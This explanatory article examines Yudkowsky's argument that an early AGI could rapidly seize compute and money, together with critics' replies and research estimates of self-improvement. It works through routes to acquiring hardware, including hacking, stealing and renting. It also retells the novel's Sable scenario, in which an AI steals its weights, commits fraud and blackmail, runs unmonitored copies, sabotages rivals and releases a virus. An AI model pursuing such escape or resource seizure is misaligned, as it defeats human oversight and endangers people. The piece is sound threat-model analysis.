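# Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that an early AGI could rapidly seize compute, money and hardware

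## What Yudkowsky claims, and about what kind of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2008 he has argued that a capable enough AI could gain more resources without waiting for people to provide them, by taking over, stealing or renting existing computers, getting money online, and eventually building its own industry.

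Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means an AI far better than any human at nearly all of that work. Compute is computing power, measured here mostly by the number of chips and how long they run. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved AI then improves it again. In a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky also calls "FOOM", an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence too quickly for people to respond. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI could use immediately.

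Yudkowsky set out much of the case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter includes an example he was still using in 2022, in which an AI orders DNA by email and builds on the proteins that come back. In late 2008 he debated the matter with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his posts, Yudkowsky explained how a sudden gain in hardware could turn a slowly improving AI into a fast one.

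In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment, asking how much an AI gains when it uses the results of its thinking to get more computing power or better methods of thinking. He calls this process cognitive reinvestment. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, with the escape from human industry near the top. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), brought the argument to general readers and added a story about one company's AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that life on Earth will end if the big AI companies succeed in making an AI smarter than humans at everything.

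### The five premises

Taken together, these texts contain an argument with five premises.

1. More resources serve almost any goal, so an AI will seek them.
2. Extra compute makes an already capable AI much more capable.
3. An AI can get a lot of compute and money quickly, without building factories.
4. An AI that is smart enough can then free itself from human industry.
5. All this can happen faster than people can react.

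The premise about goals is that agents with very different ends will seek the same means, which Yudkowsky calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It does not require malice or a built-in love of power. In the 2013 report, he credits the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. He gives the example of someone who wants an intergalactic civilization full of beings leading good lives and someone who wants to fill space with cheesecakes two hundred meters across. Both need matter and energy, and both would do better by becoming smarter. The new opening of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the 2022 list, applies the thesis to an AI that wants only paperclips. Such an AI has no ill will toward people, but it could make more paperclips by using their atoms than by leaving them alive.

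In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky supposed that an "unfriendly" AI, meaning one whose goals leave out human welfare, would get 10 units of value from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over the universe. He offered these figures as an illustration, without deriving them. He also assumed that the AI already had a decisive lead over everyone else, which makes the choice nearly trivial. An AI without that lead would be gambling. If failure left it with nothing, then on these figures it should still try to take over whenever its chance of success exceeded 1 percent. If taking over were worth 20 instead of 1,000, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. The comparison therefore gives an AI a reason to use overwhelming power once it has it, but leaves open whether a weaker AI would risk trying to gain it.

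Hanson answered that an AI that by definition sees itself in a total war would of course fight rather than trade, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". Yudkowsky replied that the AI needs no warlike attitude, since one that merely maximizes paperclips, and has not bound itself by an earlier treaty, will take everything, including people's atoms. He allows exceptions, so the claim covers "almost any goal" rather than any goal. In 2013 he thought it possible in principle to design an AI that prefers not to grow as fast as it can, though he expected this to be hard. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he warned against inferring that an AI will choose to improve itself from the fact that it can.

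Yudkowsky's premise about compute is modest. In the same chapter, he doubted that a thousand times the hardware would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence. Absorbing a huge amount of extra hardware was also only one of his four reasons to be wary of a sudden jump. The others were that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, that human ancestors made a sharp leap in what their intelligence could achieve under roughly steady selection pressure, and that self-improvement may become self-sustaining once it passes a threshold. On his account, seizing compute is therefore one way to set off a hard takeoff, but an AI could undergo one without seizing any.

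Yudkowsky's argument for speed depends on the premise that an AI can get resources without building factories. A chip factory takes years to build, so an AI that needed one could grow only at the pace of human construction. In the hard-takeoff scenario of the 2013 report, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware on existing servers, and no new factory is built until much later.

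An AI that had taken every server on Earth would still need people to generate its electricity and replace its broken chips, so the argument also requires it to become independent of human industry. Yudkowsky usually suggests it would do this through molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. In the 2022 list he asserts that an AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a moderately good connection to the world would not find it difficult to achieve this independence.

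*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes a definition from Yudkowsky's side of the debate that puts FOOM at weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff of two years would still support his argument. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no need to insist on the low end of that range. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". That is a fair reply, but it changes the premise, because over two years an AI outruns human reaction only if it, or the people who run it, can keep others from noticing.

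### How able the AI has to be

Yudkowsky does not have the same AI in mind each time. In his 2008 DNA example, he imagines a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and more than 19,000 years of thinking in the week he allows for the whole operation. He supports the figure with physics: nerve fibers carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and each synaptic operation gives off more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum of heat. This is good evidence that such a mind is physically possible, but no evidence that the first AGI would run at anything near that speed, and he did not say that it would.

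The AI in the debate, only months later, is much less capable. It runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it plans would take another fifty years. Yudkowsky wrote that to break into badly defended computers, it may need only the ability to look through a great deal of machine code and reason about it at a fairly low level, which people wouldn't regard as genius. In his main "nightmare scenario", the AI starts out dumber than the researchers who built it but makes up for this by working much faster. He thought takeoff should have begun by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before, because such an AI could redesign itself from top to bottom.

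Hanson noticed the gap in capability between these two machines. When they discussed mail-order proteins, he remarked on the "extreme degree of intelligence postulated" in a week-old box that could turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's combined. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate of the gap. He guessed that it would take some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a millionfold) before it had nanotechnology. So he never meant that the AI on a thousand processors could build a molecular factory without first becoming far more capable.

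In 2013 Yudkowsky allowed for a wide range of starting points. The low end was an improved optimizing compiler, which rewrites other programs so that they run faster but is not a general intelligence. The high end was a "fast parallel von Neumann", in effect many copies of a mind like that of the mathematician John von Neumann, all running at high speed. Such a system would be much more capable than any team of researchers that has ever existed.

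By 2022 Yudkowsky was attributing "sufficiently high cognitive powers" to the AI that frees itself from human industry, without saying how high. In the next item of the list, as MIRI prints it, he describes several levels of ability that would already be dangerous. One example is an AI that can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients. Another is an AI that can get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on however many machines it can hack. The second AI doesn't need chemistry, only skill at hacking and AI research, which people already do.

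The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers both kinds of AI. Its thesis concerns superintelligence, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the book's website, cites the book's estimate that such machines would probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. That is a hundredth of the speed Yudkowsky assumed in 2008, but it would still allow about 190 years of human thinking in a week. The book's story begins with a less advanced AI, a fictional company's new model called Sable, which has to gather money and chips before it becomes more capable.

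Yudkowsky makes two claims that need to be distinguished. The strong claim is that a roughly human-level AI could seize enough compute and money to turn itself into a superintelligence. The weak claim is that a superintelligence could take what it wanted and then do without people. The 2008 debate posts, the 2013 hard-takeoff scenario, the 2022 example of a hacking AI and the story of Sable support the strong claim. The DNA example, the 2022 passage on high cognitive powers and the thesis of the 2025 book support the weak one.

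The weak claim is far easier to believe, but it is less useful for predicting what an early AGI would do, because it assumes the superintelligence that the early AGI is supposed to become. We can infer very little about a model as good as a competent engineer from what a mind could do with 19,000 years of thought. Getting from one to the other depends on the two premises about compute, that a human-level AI can quickly get a lot more of it and that the AI would become vastly more able as a result. If both are true, the strong claim follows, and the weak claim then applies to the resulting superintelligence. If either is false, the AI remains something that companies, police forces and other AIs can contend with.

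### What he declines to predict

Yudkowsky gives no growth curve and thinks nobody can. He wrote in the debate that any real takeoff would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls and new insights, and that small irregularities would grow large because each improvement feeds into the next. "So I stick to qualitative predictions," he concluded. In 2013 he still expected no precise calculation, because researchers do not understand how thought works as well as physicists understood uranium when they built the first reactor. He hoped only to answer the cruder question of whether an AI's improvements would die out or keep leading to more improvements.

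Hanson distrusted this way of arguing. He said that new theories are easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He preferred to start from the economics of growth, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing. Yudkowsky replied that familiar cases fit too many theories at once. For example, the steady growth in computing power might depend on the passage of time, on rising investment, or on how fast the researchers think. The record up to 2008 fits all three explanations, but they lead to very different forecasts for a world in which the researchers run on the chips they design. This is a good reason to doubt simple extrapolation, but not a reason to expect a hard takeoff in particular.

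In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming large jumps anyway: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and large jumps seem probable to him. Only the third bears on whether the jumps will happen. The first two are reasons for a safety engineer to plan for them, and a reader can accept both while thinking a hard takeoff unlikely.

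He did predict that a crude self-improving AI would not climb to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also expected that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past human level without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off. And he ruled out what he took to be Hanson's expectation, that many specialized AIs would trade skills with one another and grow together with the human economy.

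Yudkowsky also described a scenario that he thought unlikely but could not rule out, and said it would count against him to some degree. In it, programmers bring an AI up to average human ability by their own efforts, and a hundred times more hardware does not set off a takeoff, because the AI either gains little from extra hardware or already uses a huge share of the world's supply. In the second case, the AI would have no large overhang of compute left to seize.

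## Why more computing power might set off runaway improvement

In "Hard Takeoff", a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a slow AI that runs on a thousand processors and has fifty years of planned changes ahead of it. The AI then acquires ten thousand times as much computing power. He supposed that this would make it only ten times as fast, so the fifty years of changes would take five. He chose the smaller speedup because simple search programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue need exponentially more computing power for each step up in strength, while human players seem to improve steadily with study, and he placed his AI somewhere between the two.

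In this example, ten thousand times as much computing power makes the AI ten times faster, so it does fifty years' work in five years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. Speed here grows with the fourth root of computing power. If that relation continued to hold, the AI would need about 46 trillion times its original hardware to do the same work in a week.

Yudkowsky therefore also argued that any improvement the AI makes to its code now runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so it does more good and is more likely to lead to other improvements. In his 2013 report, he compared this to paying $1 million for an innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1 percent better, which is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but a very good one for a $1 billion company. He did not think more hardware could make up for a hopeless design, and wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built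 database of facts about the world, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

### Passing k = 1

Whether the AI's self-improvement runs away depends on a number that Yudkowsky calls k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. If k is 0.8, one improvement leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the first gain. If k is 0.95, the total is twenty times the first gain. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

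The tenfold speedup doesn't change k by itself. An AI with a k of 0.8 that works ten times as fast reaches its fivefold gain in a tenth of the time and then stops. For runaway growth, the extra hardware must also raise k above 1, which depends on where k started. A rise from 0.95 to 1.05 is enough, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 only increases the total gain from 2 to 2.5. Yudkowsky thought that added hardware could raise an AI's k above 1, but admitted in 2013 that he saw "very little way to get any sort of quantitative grasp" on how likely this was. His example shows how a takeoff could start but gives little reason to expect one.

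Yudkowsky took k from reactor physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each added layer of uranium raised k, because a neutron had more atoms to hit before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so he used rods that absorb neutrons to keep it below 1. When he pulled one rod out far enough, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

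At that value of k, the count takes about 1,155 rounds to double. The rounds were slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as on k. Training runs for large AI models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. If every round of improvement needed a three-month run, the pace of improvement would double in about 290 years with a k of 1.0006, and in just under one year with a k of 1.2.

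Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as a simple starting point, not as an argument by analogy. He used it to set out three cases.

| Case | k | Why someone might expect it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each further gain needs exponentially more computing power, and the easy ideas run out | Millions of AIs as able as von Neumann achieve little more than one, and people remain cheaper to employ |
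| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown this way for decades, and any one AI is small beside it | The economy doubles every month to every year, by Hanson's estimate, and people have some chance to react |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with short rounds | Evolution improved brains without exponentially growing effort, and an AI can also reinvest in its own mind | A hard takeoff |

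Yudkowsky considered combustion unlikely for a self-improving AI because returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole" in the debate. But he also said the world economy has been inside that keyhole for a long time. And k can start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out, or people can hold it near 1 on purpose. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares such deliberate control to COVID policy, since governments might slow progress whenever it felt too fast and ease off whenever it felt too slow.

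### The evidence from brains

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that k could be well above 1. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If each modest gain in intelligence had required ten times the hardware, a fourfold increase would not have been enough to produce human intelligence. He also argued, in what he called an oversimplified version, that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

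His subtler argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, evolution would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew, so better mental software must have made additional brain tissue more useful. He expects an AI's code and hardware to interact in the same way, and this argument is his best support for that claim.

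Hanson replied that a factor of four falls far short of showing that evolution met no diminishing returns. Yudkowsky agreed in 2013 that we can learn very little about the exact returns from brain size, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. He also discussed at length the objection that humans may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because language let large populations build up knowledge, and that a species can acquire language only once. He answered that humans, as a young species, have probably not crossed every important threshold, since they still cannot expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own source code.

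That is a good reason to expect room above the human level, but it is weaker evidence about k. The fossil record is evidence about how hard each improvement was to find. It contains no example of the feedback that k measures, because natural selection improved hominids' brains and hominids did not redesign their own.

### Existing machines before new chips

Yudkowsky expects an AI to spread onto existing computers before it builds any, because quick returns can be reinvested sooner. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour grows more than six-thousandfold in a year if the gains are reinvested every hour, which is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. Rewriting code brings the fastest returns and building chip factories the slowest, with getting time on existing machines in between.

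The comparison holds only while the fast opportunities last, and the world has a limited number of computers. In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the case of an AI already running on a large fraction of them. Based on the figures from "Hard Takeoff", an AI that began with 1 percent of the world's computing power could gain at most a hundredfold, which would make it about three times as fast and cut fifty years to sixteen. An AI that began with 10 percent would still need 28 years. Only an AI that began with no more than a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power could get the ten-thousandfold increase.

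Yudkowsky answered that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, so it has more to gain from improving them. Each improvement would also run on all that hardware at once. This is a fair reply, but it describes a takeoff through better software, which would not require the AI to seize anything. A modern lab may already have the computing power that an AI would otherwise have to seize. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and needed about as much computing power to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

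### One AI or many

For a single AI to overpower everyone else, its improvements also have to stay with it, so that it pulls far ahead of the rest (a "local takeoff"). Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of many AIs and firms, as they do with most technologies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his argument that almost every new technology begins in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then settles on a common design, after which people share parts and methods more easily.

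Yudkowsky replied that AIs of different designs would find sharing very hard. Even two copies of the same program that learned about apples separately would end up with thoughts written, in effect, in different languages. An AI could change its own code much more easily than sell the change to an AI built differently. In 2013 he argued that China was growing at about 8 percent a year, compared with Australia's 3 percent, because China could import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never caught up with human ancestors because the useful genes did not cross between species.

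Yudkowsky also doubted that a crowd of minds could match one large mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people over the internet, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could alone, but its size did not make up for Kasparov's skill. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs, unlike Kasparov's opponents, could copy a skill directly from one to another. That would help a large population of similar AIs as much as it would help a single AI.

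Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff mainly because he thought returns on reinvestment would be very high, so even a small lead would become decisive. The difficulty of sharing was a secondary reason. By 2013, the success of open-source chess programs and Hanson's argument about common designs had moved him somewhat toward thinking a shared takeoff was possible.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual growth on other grounds in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He thought that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is good at it, and that this earlier AI will already be changing the economy. He expected the world's output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, the thousand-processor AI is an unusual case, because if ten thousand times the hardware would make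 an AI ten times as productive, its owners have a strong reason to buy much of that hardware before the AI can take it.

### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and found that Hanson had done slightly better. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, and he looked right that AI would arrive before computer simulations of whole human brains. Hanson did better on whether AI projects could share advances, because most of the field had settled on the transformer design, and an improvement to it helped with language, speech and images. Several commenters disputed this, because developers still trained most large models from scratch and had no easy way to pass knowledge between models with different training histories. Their objection applies to what a model has learned, but much less to the methods of building one,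 which spread quickly.

Hanson's view of computing power also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as able as a human's. One commenter noted that from 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in a large training run grew more than ten-thousandfold, while algorithms for one standard image task became 44 times as efficient. This growth in computing power matches the windfall described in "Hard Takeoff", except that companies paid for it over eight years. The programs of that period were not improving themselves, so their history is not a test of k. It does show that hardware matters more than Yudkowsky thought. This helps his case because an AI would gain more by seizing computers. It also hurts his case, because the AI would be less able to get far ahead on the machine where it starts and, as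 1a3orn observed, other people could more easily notice it looking for more computers.

Yudkowsky has since written that AI grew much more capable through scaling alone, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He now finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. He also believes that simple designs have generalized even more widely than he had argued they would.

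His admission bears on his 2008 prediction that programmers could not push an AI smoothly past human level without a takeoff. Developments up to late 2026 look a good deal like the early part of such a climb. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These developments count against the prediction but have not yet refuted it, because people still do essential parts of the work and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

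Yudkowsky was right that the leading AIs would be generalists rather than many specialists trading skills. It is still unclear whether one of them will pull away from the others. If two labs' models were roughly tied, the tie could end quickly once progress sped up. When capability doubles every six months, a one-week lead makes a model less than 3 percent more capable than its rival. If capability doubled every day, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable.

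### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Researchers have begun to estimate whether AI could drive its own progress without additional hardware. Forethought's measure, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency or ability when the total research effort behind it doubles. Like k, r has a threshold at 1, though the two measure different quantities.

Forethought explains runaway improvement with a simple model in which AIs write research papers. The model starts with one AI. Each AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then 1.125 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight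 months, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

Forethought estimated r at roughly 1 to 4 from past progress in image recognition, language models and other software. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stopped growing, because the past gains came while researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

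AI does not yet do all the research, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether today's partial feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In the paper's basic model, acceleration sustains itself when a + b × c is greater than 1. Here a is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which can be low or negative if ideas get harder to find. b is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

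They calculated that runaway improvement would require one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent and rising. They also warn that passing the threshold might produce only a spurt. If training has two parts that use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves that part.

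*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an even closer analogue of k, a "recursive reproduction number" that compares the gains from AI's help with the growing difficulty of the remaining research. In that model, runaway improvement begins when the gains outweigh the difficulty, not at a particular level of intelligence. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI need not be brilliant to start a takeoff, but it also means that a very able AI might not start one.

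The largest uncertainty in these estimates is how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from AI labs. In one, research labor substitutes easily for computing power, so more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on the same chips. The other accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for such a bottleneck suggestive but shaky. Even with a bottleneck, software progress could speed up a lot. Under one standard economic formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it about thirty times faster.

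Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether an AI trying to become more capable would need much more computing power. In one, thinking can replace experiments, so the AI can improve itself using the computers its developer already gives it and would gain comparatively little by stealing others. In the other, experiments have to grow, so the AI cannot get far without many more chips, and a takeoff would depend on whether it could obtain them.

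## How an AI might get computers and money

Yudkowsky has described three ways for an AI to get more computing power from machines that already exist. In 2008 he suggested that an AI might take over badly defended computers across the internet, or find work that pays well enough to rent a huge number of machines and leave many of them free for its own use. In his 2013 report, the AI gets time on server clusters by "buying (or stealing)" it.

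### Taking, buying and renting

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky contrasted the hominid brain, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected an AI to be good at finding weak points in machine code, because people can't perceive code the way they see pictures and must work through it piece by piece.

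The five minutes now look far too short. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2025 book fills an eight-terabyte file, which would take more than a week to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Running a single copy would take about a hundred GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, all constantly exchanging data. Millions of hacked home computers are therefore a poor substitute for a data center. Hacked GPU servers would work much better, but there are fewer of them, and their owners pay for every hour and have good reason to notice missing capacity.

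Of the three routes, only renting could pay for its own growth. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that finds "an application for which there is effectively unlimited demand" and needs only half of its rented computing power to pay the bills. Each chip used for that work would earn twice its own rent, so an AI that used all its chips this way could rent twice as many in the next billing period. With monthly bills, 2,000 chips would become 256,000 in seven months. During those months the AI would have no chips left for its own projects, and if it kept half of them for itself, the number of chips would not grow.

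The speed of growth depends heavily on the profit margin. Going from 2,000 chips to 200,000 would take 21 months if 80 percent of the chips had to work to cover the rent, and seven and a half years if 95 percent did.

Demand would also limit the AI's growth. Cloud companies have charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU. At that price, 200,000 GPUs cost $3.5 billion to $7 billion a year. To earn twice its rent, an AI would have to sell $7 billion to $14 billion of work a year without its customers finding out who was doing it. It would also struggle to keep that margin. The owner of a chip that can earn $6 an hour has little reason to rent it out for $3, and if the AI were a stolen copy of a commercial model, its developer would be selling the same work. A new and very profitable business can double every month for a while, but Yudkowsky gave no reason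 to expect an AI to find one.

### Sable's 2,000 GPUs

In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional company Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies they run begin to coordinate. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable then steals its own weights from Galvanic and gets access to 2,000 GPUs through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from server farms. One copy runs on those GPUs continuously, unmonitored, and coordinates all the others.

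Renting 2,000 GPUs for a year would cost $35 million to $70 million at the same hourly prices. The lower figure equals the pay of 350 remote workers earning $100,000 each, so an AI able to do skilled remote work could plausibly earn that much. Sable later makes some of its money by posing as remote freelancers and gets more from scams.

With 2,000 GPUs, Sable would have only 1 percent of the computing power it had for its night of mathematics. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling, quotes the book's figures for that night. Each GPU produces a hundred "vectors" a second, which are lists of 16,384 numbers that Sable uses in place of words, and the total passes one trillion. The same amount of thinking would take about 67 days on 2,000 GPUs. If a vector is worth one English word, as the book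 supposes for comparison, Sable would still think as many words a day on 2,000 GPUs as 90,000 people do. But Sable also performs better when it runs on more machines at once, so with a hundredth of the chips it might be less clever as well as slower.

Yudkowsky and Soares address this by having Sable do most of its work elsewhere. Sable uses the 2,000 GPUs mainly to plan unobserved, and people give it most of the computing power it ends up with. Customers pay for the chips that run its other copies. Sable also breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model about to go on sale, with a version of its own design, which the public then pays to run. Later Sable causes an epidemic, and people devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini because it can design a cure for each patient.

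In the story, the stolen chips don't set off a takeoff either. Sable tries to improve itself but gives up, because further training would change its goals and it can't yet redesign itself by hand. It becomes a superintelligence only three years after leaving Galvanic, once it understands how its own thinking works. The plot is therefore weak support for the claim that an early AGI could seize enough computing power to make itself superintelligent.

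In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from the plausible ones. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story would then have jumped straight to superintelligence, and Sable would not have needed to steal chips because Galvanic would have been supplying them.

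### Detection, rivals and time to respond

Hanson objected in 2008 that the more an AI depends on distant suppliers, the harder it is for the AI to build up equipment in secret. Yudkowsky replied that "a halfway transhuman social intelligence" could explain away or bribe its way past nearly anything. They were discussing factories, but the same dispute arises over chips. Yudkowsky's reply assumes the AI is already better than people at deceiving people, which an early AGI might not be.

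The larger an AI's operation, the easier it is to notice and stop. An AI that rents a few hundred GPUs looks like any other small customer, while one that rents 200,000 would be among the largest customers of any cloud company. Every new purchase gives banks another chance to notice the AI and freeze its accounts, and cloud companies another chance to cut it off. The AI might respond by splitting into many small groups, which could be hard to eliminate, just as police have seldom eliminated a criminal network completely. But groups that survive by staying small cannot also double every month. An AI at roughly human level might therefore be hard to get rid of but unable to grow very much.

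Lawful users would also have far more chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, reported that a little-known startup was raising money for a two-gigawatt data center. At two kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, it could run a million GPUs, 500 times as many as Sable stole. If an escaped AI had to compete with companies by running the same kind of model on fewer chips, it would fall further behind each year. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having Sable work inside the companies' own data centers. The companies can inspect what runs there and switch it off, so this plan works only while they trust the model.

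Those owners would also have AIs of their own. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic". Even so, Sable worries about rivals more than anything else in the book. It sabotages competing companies but cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks are not connected to the internet, which is partly why it releases the virus. The defenders' AIs fail in the story largely because so many of them are copies of Sable. Several unrelated models would be much harder for an attacker to corrupt all at once.

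In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book in Asterisk, Collier argued that such details matter because different stories of takeover call for different policies. The strict chip monitoring that Yudkowsky and Soares want, for example, would help against a hidden cluster, but less against a trusted model running on known chips. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, Collier added that no particular IQ makes a system capable of taking over the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and she thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond.

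Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their example was Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when people can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. The analogy depends on the assumption that people learn nothing useful from the young dragons, which is the point in dispute.

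Barnett and his colleagues also complain that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about AIs weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their story as a prediction. They compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where nobody can foresee the program's moves but everyone knows it will win. People know this because Stockfish has won so many games. No AI has a comparable record of gaining money and chips against opposition, but researchers have begun to test whether AIs have the necessary skills.

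The philosopher William MacAskill, another reviewer, found the book's arguments worse than he had expected. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, the first year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, though he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump. He also said that building up computing power is slower and easier to control than improving software, at least until someone has nanotechnology.

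### Tests of copying, hacking and earning

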